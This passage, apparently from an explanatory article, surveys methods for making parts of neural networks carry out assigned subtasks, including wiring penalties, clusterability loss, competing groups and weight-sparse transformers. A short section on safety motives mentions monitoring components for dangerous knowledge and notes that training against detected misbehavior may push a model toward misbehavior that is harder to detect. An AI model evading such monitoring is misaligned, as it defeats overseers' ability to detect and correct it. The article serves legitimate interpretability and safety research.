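# Training neural networks so that each part carries out an assigned subtask

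## What it means to give a part of a network a job

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples until the outputs are right. Ordinary training evaluates only those outputs. It doesn't specify which part of the network does what, and afterwards nobody can simply look up where a given step happens. Several families of methods are meant to specify some of this in advance. A designer picks a part of the network (a component), chooses a function for it to compute (its assigned subtask), and arranges the connections, the training or the weights themselves so that the component ends up computing it. A component may be a single unit or a block with millions of weights.

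### Layers, weights and gradients

A neural network consists of units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The output is the unit's activation. Activations depend on the input, but the weights are fixed after training. Units come in layers, each feeding the next, and the activations of a layer with $d$ units form a point in a $d$-dimensional space. A network can therefore represent information along a direction in this space, meaning a fixed mixture of many units, without any single unit representing it.

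Training starts from random weights. For each batch of examples, the procedure computes a loss, one number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Nobody specifies what a unit in the middle of the network should represent. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

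The transformer, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has a little more anatomy. It breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one, the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, every layer reads the stream $h$ and adds to it in two steps:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

The attention step runs several attention heads in parallel. Each head computes how much weight the current token should give to other tokens and copies over a mixture of information from them. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block is a small ordinary network that processes each token's list separately. Since the heads and MLP blocks only add to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the starting values plus everything they have added so far.

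*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that the work of a trained network does not divide neatly by neuron, head or layer. Heads and blocks are therefore a poorer fit for a division of labor than they appear.

### Why training leaves the division of labor open

The simplest reason is that units have no fixed places. If two units in a layer are swapped along with their connections, the network computes exactly what it did before. Much larger changes can also leave the outputs the same. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows this for a two-layer network without the nonlinear step, which computes $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves every output the same because the two changes cancel, but the activations in between can look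 entirely different. In one example, Braun, Grant and Saxe chose weights that solved a task about items in a hierarchy and also made the middle-layer activations form the shape of an elephant when plotted.

Some constraints narrow the choice of solution. Braun and colleagues found that among the solutions with the smallest weights, the task determines how similar the network's internal representations of any two items are, so the representations can vary only by rotation and reflection. Requiring the network to tolerate noise in its weights also removes most of the freedom, but requiring it to tolerate noise in its inputs or perform well on new data does not. Even so, a rotation is enough to change what each unit represents.

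Nonlinear networks show the same looseness. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could enumerate every sub-network. Many different sub-networks computed XOR perfectly on their own, and two different algorithms each matched the network's internal states without error. There are therefore several correct but incompatible accounts of which part of this network does what.

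Training can also find an awkward arrangement. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) examines networks that take the coordinates of a pixel and return its color. One conventionally trained network draws a symmetrical skull with no visible fault, but it produces the two sides through separate pathways that interfere with each other. Slightly changing individual weights reveals this, but no test of the finished picture would. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) gives an exact version of the problem. In it, a network of four noisy units connected in a loop and another connected in a chain follow identical input–output laws. Behavior alone therefore cannot distinguish them, but recording one interior unit does so at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

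A further obstacle is that a single unit often helps represent several features, a feature being whatever inside the network corresponds to one concept. Researchers call such units polysemantic and find them all over language models. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a layer with $d$ units represents many more than $d$ features, which lie along directions that are not quite perpendicular. Two units can represent three features, for example, if the three directions lie 120 degrees apart. Reading off one feature then picks up $-0.5$ of each of the others, and a function that sets negative values to zero removes the error so long as only one feature is active at a time. This explanation is unproven, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic units arose even though there were enough units for each feature to have its own. Either way, a unit left to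 ordinary training will probably not do only one job.

### Three grades of success

Suppose a network looks at two handwritten digits side by side and outputs their sum. Its designer assigns ten units in a middle layer to the left digit, one for each value from 0 to 9, and another ten to the right digit. The later layers are meant to add the two digits. The middle layer also has units with no assigned subtask. If the sums are correct after training, is the left-digit component doing its job?

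In the weakest sense, a component has its assigned job if it carries the information the job needs. One can test this by training a probe, a small separate classifier, to recover the left digit from the activations of those ten units. If the probe succeeds, the units encode the digit, but the later layers may not use it, since they could be working from the unassigned units instead.

At the next grade, the network uses the component, which we can establish only by intervening on it. Suppose the network is shown a 3 and a 5 and answers 8. We run it again on the same images, but set the ten left-digit units to the activations they take when the left digit is a 7. This is called an interchange intervention. If the adding layers rely on those units, the answer becomes 12. Ablation is a cruder test, in which we switch the component off, or replace its output with an uninformative value such as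 its average over many inputs, and see what the network does worse. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of networks built to be understandable, uses this grade as its boundary. It counts a design as intrinsically interpretable only if modifying the design's interpretable parts directly alters the output.

The strictest grade is exclusivity, which requires that no other part of the network do the component's job and that the component do no other job. Ablating the left-digit component tests the first requirement. The network then has information about only the right digit, so ten sums are equally likely and its best guess should be correct one time in ten. If it still gets 60 percent of the sums right, information about the left digit must be reaching the output by another route. A swap can expose the same fault, because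 a network that averaged two copies of the left digit would output 10 in the example above instead of 12. A swap can also test the second requirement. If the network also reports the color of the ink, swapping in the component's activations from a 7 in blue ink should not change the reported color.

A network can add correctly without meeting even the weakest grade. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out that a network with this layout may swap the digits, holding the right one in the units named for the left and the left one in the units named for the right, since $a + b = b + a$. They call a correct answer reached through the wrong concepts a reasoning shortcut. In their driving example, the rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A model that treats pedestrians as red lights can still stop every time it should, but it can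 make mistakes when somebody reuses its "red light" unit under a different rule.

The number of ways a network can read its inputs and still get every training answer right depends on the training data. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) describes a training set with only four sums: 0+0, 0+1, 2+3 and 2+4. Three readings of the digits give the right answer to all four. The first is the intended one. In the second, 2 is read as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, and in the third, 2 is read as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2. For 3+4, which is not in the training set, the three readings give 7, 5 and 3.

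The wiring also affects how many ways a network can read the digits and still get every sum right. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) considers all 100 digit pairs. If one block reads both digits jointly, it can confuse any pair with any other that has the same sum, which allows about $5 \times 10^{78}$ such readings. If the network instead uses the same block to read each digit separately, only one reading is possible. Two identical digits $c$ must add up to $2c$, so the block must read each as $c$.

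Networks do not always learn the shortcuts that a task allows. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) trained networks on digit arithmetic from the results alone and looked for correct results that rested on wrong digits. There were 94 in 40,000 evaluations, all where the answer was a product equal to zero, so one digit was zero and the other could be anything. Twelve other answers also allowed wrong digits but produced no shortcuts. However, these are small tasks with clean rules, and a designer who assigns a subtask inside a language model seldom has a rule that constrains the component so tightly.

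### What people hope to gain

If a component had a known job, a monitor could check it to tell, for example, whether a model is drawing on knowledge of pathogens, without first having to find where that knowledge sits. Searching for it after training gives weaker assurance. Barez and colleagues discuss a direction in the residual stream that controls whether a language model refuses a request, and caution that finding one such direction does not rule out others. *From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026) adds that only a fraction of the features recovered by one popular search method reappear when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. For monitoring, the more important half of exclusivity is that no other part does the job, because inactivity in one component is weak evidence that a computation isn't happening if it can run somewhere else.

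Removal has the same requirement. If everything a model has learned about a dangerous subject sits in one region, a developer can delete that region. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed this as a way to make a model lack a capability rather than merely decline to show it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) put dangerous knowledge into modules that a provider can switch on for trusted users and off for everyone else. The other half of exclusivity, that the component does only its assigned job, matters here because removing the component also removes anything else it was doing.

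Correcting an intermediate value requires less. If the digit network misreads a smudged 8 on the left as a 3, a person can set the left-digit component to 8, and the network will compute the sum from the corrected digit, provided its later layers use that component. Doctors or engineers could in principle correct a model on one point they know about and let it finish the calculation.

Testing parts separately has the strictest requirements. The adding layers of the digit network can receive only 100 different pairs of clean digit values, so one could test them on every pair and then measure the digit reader alone on labeled images. This works only if nothing passes between the two parts except the digit values, and if each value stands for the digit it is named after. Marconato and colleagues observe that a formal check of whether a vehicle always stops for pedestrians is of little use if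 the "pedestrian" unit responds to something else.

### Imposing structure only where it counts

None of these hopes requires an account of the whole network. Cloud and colleagues argue that controlling the mechanisms behind a limited set of properties, such as hazardous knowledge or the capacity for deception, might be enough for significant safety guarantees. They consider it infeasible to specify a network's internals by hand, so they want to shape them with labeled data, an approach they call mechanistic supervision. *Selective modularity*, a 2025 research agenda by members of the same team, proposes that developers impose structure where a safety property depends on it and leave the rest of the network to ordinary training. One hypothetical example is a physics research assistant that is ignorant of human society, cybersecurity and its own situation.

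They argue that trying to make everything in a network legible involves tradeoffs, and they expect a targeted method to do better. They also worry that when developers train against the bad behavior they detect, this pushes the model toward misbehavior that is a little harder to detect, if the model is capable of it. Confining certain learning to a chosen region, and intervening there after training, adds no such pressure.

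The same paper describes several ways this could fail. Control over internals is cruder than control over behavior. Imposing enough structure to secure a meaningful safety property may reduce the network's ability to fit its training data too much, or the properties that can be achieved may turn out not to help. Learning one thing can also teach the network another, a problem the paper calls entanglement. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, learned an internal code from the digits 0 to 4 that also served to rebuild 5 to 9 accurately. If handwritten digits overlap this much, virology is unlikely to be easy to separate from the rest of biology.

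A highly capable model might also work out the missing knowledge again from the material in front of it. The authors accept this, but argue that having to do so would still make harmful work less effective and easier to monitor. They put more weight on developers' ability to check that a capability is missing before release, by trying hard to restore it with further training. No comparable check exists for good behavior in unfamiliar situations. But the test assumes that a capability is absent if retraining doesn't restore it, and the agenda lists that assumption as an open question.

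### Where the designer's specification enters

Surveys classify these methods differently. Shani sorts them by stage (training objective, architecture, use of the finished model, later analysis) and notes that no shared benchmark compares designs across stages. Barez and colleagues separate semantic constraints, which fix human concepts in advance, from structural ones such as sparsity, which let a network form features that nobody listed. For someone who wants a particular component to do a particular job, it is most useful to sort the methods by what the designer has to specify.

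| What the designer specifies | In the digit network | What training can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring: which units may connect, or which connections carry a penalty | Few connections run between two groups of units | Whether groups that are separate in their connections (structural modularity) also do different jobs (functional modularity) |
| Modules: separate blocks with their own weights | One block sees the left image, another the right, and a third receives their outputs | What the blocks pass to one another |
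| Data: which examples may update which component (gradient routing) | Images of a 7 update only one group of units | Whether other units learn about 7s from related examples |
| Unit labels: the concept that each unit stands for (a concept bottleneck) | The left-digit units receive the true left digit as a training target | What else their activations carry (leakage) |
| Swap behavior: the output that should follow an interchange intervention | With a 7 swapped in for the 3, the target becomes 12 | How the component responds to swaps outside the training set |
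| Weights: values computed from a program (a compiled model) | A program for addition supplies the weights of the adding layers | Whether the program survives further training |

These options require very different amounts of knowledge. A designer can penalize wiring without any theory of how the task works. To route data or label units, someone must know which examples or concepts belong where. To specify swap behavior, the designer needs a causal model, which is a small program or graph that states how the intermediate values combine into the answer. To compile weights, the designer needs a complete program for that part of the network. All of this is easy to supply for adding two digits, but nobody knows how to write such a program for most of what a language model does.

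## Penalties that pull a network into separate clusters

The usual way to penalize wiring is to add a term to the loss that grows with the connections between distant units, or between units in different groups. Gradient descent then shrinks those connections unless they improve the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. This reliably produces networks with separate clusters of units, but it is much less reliable at giving those clusters separate jobs.

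### Charging connections by length

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced brain-inspired modular training, which gives each unit in a network a position and penalizes connections according to their length. Units in an ordinary network have no fixed positions, and the standard penalties depend only on the size of the weights. The idea comes from the brain, where a long nerve fiber uses energy, takes up space and delays the signal.

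The procedure starts by placing the units on a plane. Each layer's units spread evenly along a horizontal line of length $A$, and neighboring layers lie a height $y_*$ apart. The length $d$ of a connection is the horizontal distance between its two ends plus $y_*$. Training then minimizes

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\Big(\sum_{i,j,k} d_{ijk}\,|w_{ijk}| + \sum_{i,j} y_*\,|b_{ij}|\Big)$$

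Here $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $w_{ijk}$ is the weight from unit $j$ in one layer to unit $k$ in the next, $b_{ij}$ is a constant that a unit adds to its total, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $A = 0$, all connections have the same length, and the penalty becomes the standard L1 penalty, which drives many weights to zero regardless of which units they connect.

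Gradient descent can get stuck with long connections that are too useful to shrink. So about every 200 training steps, the procedure picks the units in each layer with the largest incoming and outgoing weights. It swaps each one with another unit in the same layer if that lowers the connection penalty, choosing the swap that lowers it most. These swaps don't change the network's outputs.

In a small example, two units sit at horizontal positions 0 and 1, and two more sit directly above them at a height of 0.1. The lower left unit connects to the upper right one with a weight of 2, and the lower right unit connects to the upper left one with a weight of 3. Both connections have length 1.1, so the total penalty is $1.1 \times 2 + 1.1 \times 3 = 5.5$. If the upper units swap positions, both connections run straight up and the penalty falls to $0.1 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 3 = 0.5$, ignoring the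 upper units' outgoing connections. The penalty also pulls each weight toward zero in proportion to the connection's length, so it pulls 11 times as hard on a diagonal connection as on a vertical one.

### What appeared in small networks

Liu and colleagues first trained networks to compute formulas. One network had two outputs that depended on different inputs, $y_1 = x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4)$ and $y_2 = (x_1 + x_3)^3$, and it split into two groups with no visible connection between them. Another computed $\sqrt{(x_1 - x_2)^2 + (x_3 - x_4)^2}$. Only one unit stayed active in one of its layers, and its activation closely tracked the quantity under the root. A network with the outputs $x_1^2$, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2$ ended up with three active units in its second hidden layer, one for each square. Each formula has a decomposition that needs little wiring, and training found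 it without anyone specifying the intermediate quantities.

When trained to classify points from two interlocking crescents, the network shrank to six useful hidden units. Removing any one of the remaining weights caused errors, and Liu and colleagues could write the whole classifier as a short formula.

On the algorithmic tasks, separate clusters did not always match separate subtasks. A network that learned to add two numbers modulo 59 developed three parallel groups that look independent in a diagram, but disabling one group cut accuracy from 100 percent to 15, 29 or 34 percent, depending on the group. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, in which each group works on the whole problem and the output depends on their combined scores. In a small transformer that had to infer a multiplier from one worked example, several units correlated with the multiplier but none determined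 it alone.

The penalty barely reduced classification accuracy, which stayed at 100 percent on three tasks and fell from 98.5 to 98.0 percent on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. On the formulas, the loss rose by about a quarter for the one with independent parts, eightfold for the shared squares and elevenfold for the square root, though it remained small in all three. Every experiment ran on a laptop processor in two hours or less, and Liu and colleagues left open whether the method works at larger scale.

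The wiring also depended on the random starting weights. In the modular addition task, Liu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to these weights. The groups mostly kept their positions, but the connections from the second hidden layer to the output were quite different. Other random starting weights produced different numbers of groups.

Liu and colleagues hoped such networks would also suit other methods of analysis. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this with a program that searches for circuits, the small parts of a network that each produce one behavior. Nainani trained five MNIST networks: one without penalties, one with the plain L1 penalty, one with brain-inspired modular training, one with that method minus its distance penalty, and one with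 that method minus its swaps. To find a circuit for detecting circles, the program ran a network on an image of a 3 and copied in activations from a run on an 8, one unit at a time. It kept the units that moved the output closest to the output for the 8.

The table gives the average gap between the full network's raw scores for each digit and the circuit's.

| Training | Gap, circles | Gap, straight lines | Search time, circles |
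|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 95.4 s |
| L1 penalty only | 2.34 | 1.38 | 94.3 s |
| Brain-inspired modular training | 1.27 | 1.33 | 93.8 s |

Most of the improvement came from the L1 penalty, which makes networks sparse without regard to position. Weight-sparse transformers, trained with most of their weights at zero, rely on sparsity alone. For straight lines, the further gain from distance and swaps was well within the margin of error. For circles, they made the search less than 2 percent faster. Swapping also raised the memory needed for training by about half and made training much slower. Nainani also warns that a network with so few connections may be left with only polysemantic units, in which case even a small circuit would not be interpretable.

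### Penalizing weights that cross between clusters

Units don't need positions if the designer simply sorts them into clusters. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, did this with what they called an enmeshment loss. A revised version of the work, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, renamed it the clusterability loss. For a weight matrix $W$ between two layers, clusterability is the share of squared weight that stays inside clusters:

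$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\,\mathbb{1}[i \text{ and } j \text{ are in the same cluster}]}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} - \lambda C$$

If two connections inside clusters have weights of 3 and two connections between clusters have weights of 1, then $C = 18/20 = 0.9$. The 2024 formula used the weights without squaring them, so a weight of 3 and a weight of −3 would cancel out. Squaring prevents this and penalizes large weights between clusters especially heavily. With $k$ clusters of equal size and no structure in the weights, $C$ is about $1/k$.

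Ordinary training does not raise $C$ far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Golechha and colleagues divided a trained image classifier into two clusters, using an algorithm that looks for strongly connected groups, and found $C \approx 0.6$. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) had earlier reported that trained networks are usually more clusterable than untrained ones, and that large image classifiers are more clusterable than 99 of 100 copies with shuffled weights. Training therefore produces some clustering, but not enough for anyone to study one cluster and ignore the rest.

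Golechha and colleagues used the penalty to raise clusterability to 0.99 in one layer of small image classifiers, with similar accuracy. They first trained the networks for one pass through the data, then used an algorithm to choose the clusters. In the 2025 version, they reported that choosing clusters this way brought no lasting benefit, so they divided each layer into consecutive blocks of equal size instead. A designer can therefore decide before training which units will form a cluster, but not what the cluster will do.

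The penalty also seemed to make circuits smaller. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the circuits for recognizing each class had on average 61 percent more parameters in the unpenalized network than in the penalized one. Golechha and colleagues argue that the network must have reorganized itself, because by their count the penalized connections are only 0.37 percent of its parameters. But each circuit has at most about 1 percent of the network's parameters, so losing some of the penalized connections could explain part of the difference.

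The two versions of the paper reach opposite conclusions about whether the penalty makes clusters specialize. The 2024 version ran the classifier with all clusters but one switched off and found that single clusters could recognize certain classes almost unaided, which it took as evidence that the penalty had produced specialists. The 2025 version added a control, an ordinary network divided into the same kind of arbitrary blocks. Those blocks also specialized in classes, so the 2025 version concluded that the penalty had not increased specialization.

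Golechha and colleagues also tried the penalty on transformers, including language models. A one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113 perfectly with all its matrices almost completely clustered, and it used the same algorithm as an ordinary transformer. In Pythia-70m, which has about 70 million parameters, fine-tuning with the penalty raised clusterability for four clusters from 0.24 to 0.97. When Gemma, which has about a billion parameters, was trained on chemistry questions with the penalty, its clusters hardly specialized by type of problem, and it performed worse than a version without the penalty. The results for GPT-2 conflict. In one test, no single cluster could handle 80 percent of the items, but an appendix reports that for many items any of three clusters could.

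There is also a theoretical reason to expect clustering to make a network less capable. Superposition relies on the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a layer, which grows exponentially with the number of units. If each feature must stay within one of $k$ clusters, that number falls from roughly $e^{cn}$ to $k\,e^{cn/k}$, where $n$ is the number of units and $c$ depends on how close to perpendicular the directions must be. With $cn = 20$ and four clusters, it falls from about 485 million to about 600. Golechha and colleagues welcome the smaller search space because it makes features easier to look for, but acknowledge that the network becomes less expressive.

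### Does separate wiring give separate jobs?

Béna and Goodman studied this with a task whose possible division of labor they knew beforehand. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), they built a network from two modules of 100 units each and showed each module one handwritten digit. The network had to return one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. In an efficient solution, each module recognizes its own digit and sends the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd.

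Units within a module were all connected to one another. Between the modules, Béna and Goodman allowed only a fraction $p$ of the possible connections, and varied it. They measured structural modularity with a standard quantity, $Q$, which compares the share of connections inside modules with the share that random wiring would give. For this network,

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

so $Q$ is 0 when every cross-connection is present and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as they disappear.

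They measured functional modularity in three ways. One test retrained a small readout on each module, passing through a bottleneck of five units, to see which digit it could name. Another looked for the 5 percent of weights most useful for recognizing a given digit and counted how many lay in each module. The last compared a module's activations across inputs that shared one digit. In each case, the specialization score is

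$$S = \frac{M_{\text{own}} - M_{\text{other}}}{M_{\text{own}} + M_{\text{other}}}$$

where $M_{\text{own}}$ is the result for the module's own digit and $M_{\text{other}}$ the result for the other module's digit. A module from which the readout names its own digit 90 percent of the time and the other digit 30 percent of the time scores 0.5.

On the readout and activation tests, specialization began to rise only above $Q = 0.49$, where the network has fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. On the weight test, it began to rise earlier, but not substantially until about $Q = 0.4$. At $Q = 0.35$, where the network has about one in six of the possible connections between modules, the modules showed little or no specialization. Béna and Goodman conclude that designers who want functional modularity need extremely sparse connections between modules or, perhaps better,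 some other way to induce it.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found the same pattern with modules of 25 units. Modules also specialized more when each received only its own digit. When both modules received both digits, specialization depended mostly on size, and appeared when a module became too small to recognize two digits alone. Specialization weakened when the two digits tended to match, since knowing one then helps predict the other, and strengthened when the two modules drew their inputs from different datasets. It also changed over time as information passed between the modules. Having fewer cross-connections favored specialization but lowered test accuracy.

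These are toy networks, and the threshold of 0.49 may not hold for other networks. But the mechanism is probably general. The task requires one bit to pass between the modules, even a few dozen connections can carry far more, and nothing in the loss discourages the network from using the extra capacity.

The result can also depend on how one defines a functional group. In *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) grouped units by the information they carry about the inputs and, separately, by their relation to the outputs. The two groupings agreed very little, so a cluster that seems specialized in the inputs it responds to may not have a specialized effect on the outputs.

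### Making groups of units compete

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, constrain which units are active rather than constraining the weights. They divide a layer into $K$ groups and, for each image, keep only the group with the strongest overall activation, setting the others to zero. This resembles a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input to a few of many separate blocks, but it uses no additional network for routing.

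Left to itself, such a system can send everything to one group, because a group that is slightly ahead receives more training and pulls further ahead. Rossigneux and Haroun prevent this with an extra loss term. They convert the activation strengths for image $x_i$ into probabilities $q(x_i)$ over the groups, and add

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{route}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H\big(q(x_i)\big) - H(\bar{q})$$

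where $B$ is the number of images in the batch, $\bar{q}$ is the average of the probabilities over those images, and $H$ is entropy, which is zero when one group has all the probability and $\ln K$ when it is spread evenly. With four groups, the term reaches its minimum of $-\ln 4 \approx -1.39$ if each image clearly selects one group and each group receives a quarter of the images. If every image selects the same group, or if no image shows any preference, the term is zero.

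Competition between groups worked better than penalizing weights. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, the network with competing groups reached 57.8 percent accuracy, against 58.8 percent for an ordinary network and 57.7 percent for one trained with the clusterability loss. Rossigneux and Haroun also measured how much the strongest group reveals about the class of the image, on a scale from 0 to 1.39. The score was 0.65 with competition, 0.04 for the ordinary network and 0.05 with the clusterability loss. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance, even though the routing term never used the labels. A small vision transformer lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy with competing groups in one layer and gained 0.4 points with them in another.

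The ablation results are more mixed. For each class, Rossigneux and Haroun found the group that was most often strongest and switched it off.

| Training | Layer | Drop on the group's own classes | Drop on other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing groups | Second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary | Second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Clusterability loss | Second | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
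| Competing groups | Third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Clusterability loss | Third | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |

The drops are in percentage points of accuracy. In the second layer, removing a competing group was hardly more selective than removing an arbitrary block of an ordinary network, even though the two differ greatly in what they reveal about the class. The clusterability loss had the widest gap in that layer, but a few of its clusters dominated most of the classes. Competition did clearly better in the third layer, but accuracy on other classes still fell by 9 points, so the groups also contributed to classes outside their apparent specialty.

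Switching off the losing groups during training also mattered. When all groups stayed active and only the extra loss term was applied, their activation strengths still reflected the classes, but individual groups did not work reliably alone.

### Why a penalty does not choose the function

None of these loss terms describes a subtask. The clusterability loss depends only on the magnitudes of the weights and on which units belong together. Swapping two clusters of equal size, like swapping two units, changes neither the predictions nor the penalty, so which cluster gets which job depends on chance. The difference is only in how the clusters are labeled, and a designer could look up the assignment after training.

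A bigger problem is that very different divisions of labor can satisfy the same penalty. The routing term is at its minimum whenever the network clearly assigns each image to one group and divides the images equally among the groups. Sorting photographs by animal would achieve this, and so would sorting them by background color. The prediction loss favors whichever division helps with the task, which may not be the one the designer intended.

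A theorem about a related problem, disentanglement, makes this kind of ambiguity precise. Disentanglement means learning a representation in which each coordinate follows one underlying factor of the data, such as an object's size or brightness. Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can do this from unlabeled data without further assumptions. Suppose that $d > 1$ independent factors $z$ generate the data $x$, so that $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, although each coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$.

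For an illustration, let size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$ be independent and follow the standard bell curve, and define

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

These mixtures are also independent and follow the standard bell curve. A program that drew $u_1$ and $u_2$ at random, converted them back into size and brightness, and rendered the picture would produce the same distribution of pictures as a program that drew size and brightness directly. Locatello explains in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) that a representation that is disentangled with respect to one set of factors must be entangled with respect to the other, because a change in one original factor changes all the mixed ones. More pictures would not reveal which program made them, since both programs give every picture the same probability.

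The theorem assumes that the factors are independent, although *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the paper, expects a similar result without this assumption. The theorem also assumes that the method has access only to $x$, and it allows for any process that might have generated the data, though real data may have more structure. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) accepts that some methods may naturally settle on the true factors in practice. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that holds for all data without supervision or built-in assumptions.

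It does not apply directly to the networks in this section. They trained on correct answers, which can rule out many arrangements, and a wiring penalty is itself a built-in assumption. The penalty of Liu and colleagues also favors the factors over their mixtures when the factors are the inputs. Passing on $z_1$ and $z_2$ unchanged takes two weights of 1, so the absolute values add up to 2. Computing $u_1$ and $u_2$ takes four weights with absolute values of about 0.71, which add up to 2.83. (The squared weights add up to 2 in both cases, so a penalty on squares would not distinguish them.) This helps explain why the formula networks separated so neatly, since their inputs were already the quantities that mattered. In a photograph the inputs are pixels, and there is little reason to expect the wiring with the lowest penalty to match concepts like size or brightness.

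Training still cannot favor the intended arrangement over another that scores equally well on everything in the loss. With a wiring penalty, a cluster takes on the designer's chosen subtask only if that happens to give the best balance between accuracy and a low penalty. In Béna and Goodman's experiments, each module had an obvious job because they had wired the inputs so that each module saw a different digit. The sparse links between the modules only helped to preserve that assignment.

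## Training with most weights set to zero

A wiring penalty lets a network keep any connection that improves its predictions enough, while a stricter approach limits the number of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models at OpenAI with as few as one nonzero weight in a thousand. They hoped that a network with so few connections would do simple tasks in ways a person could trace from input to output.

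### Keeping only the largest weights

The models resemble GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and learn to predict the next token of Python code. Each training step starts with an ordinary gradient update. Then, in each weight matrix, the procedure keeps the entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix held the weights 0.9, −0.1, 0.05, 0.3, −0.7 and 0.2 and the limit were two, the procedure would keep only 0.9 and −0.7. Training still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so a weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough to be kept.

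Networks learn poorly if they are this sparse from the start, so the share of weights kept begins at 100 percent and shrinks steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80 percent for the largest and sparsest models. The limit on activations is milder, with about a quarter of them nonzero at each point in the network. Gao and colleagues also added one dense table that records which token tends to follow which, so that the sparse weights don't have to store these patterns.

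The limit on nonzero weights makes it harder to spread a concept across many residual channels, which are the individual numbers in the residual stream. Most of these models have 2,048 channels. A neuron in a dense model can read from all of them, so hundreds of channels can share one concept. In a sparse model, each neuron that reads the concept needs another nonzero weight for every extra channel that carries it.

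### Pruning down to a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. One is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it alone.

This search works on very small pieces. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single read from or write to a residual channel, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The search gives each node $i$ an adjustable number $\tau_i$ and replaces its activation $x_i$ with

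$$m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \tau_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the node's average activation over the training data. A node with $m_i = 0$ therefore stays at its average whatever the input. Gradient descent adjusts the $\tau_i$ to minimize the loss on the task plus a charge for every node kept, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Since the switch from 0 to 1 is abrupt and gives no slope to follow, the procedure uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place. The target is a task loss of 0.15, which is what a model gets if it gives the right token a probability of about 86 percent.

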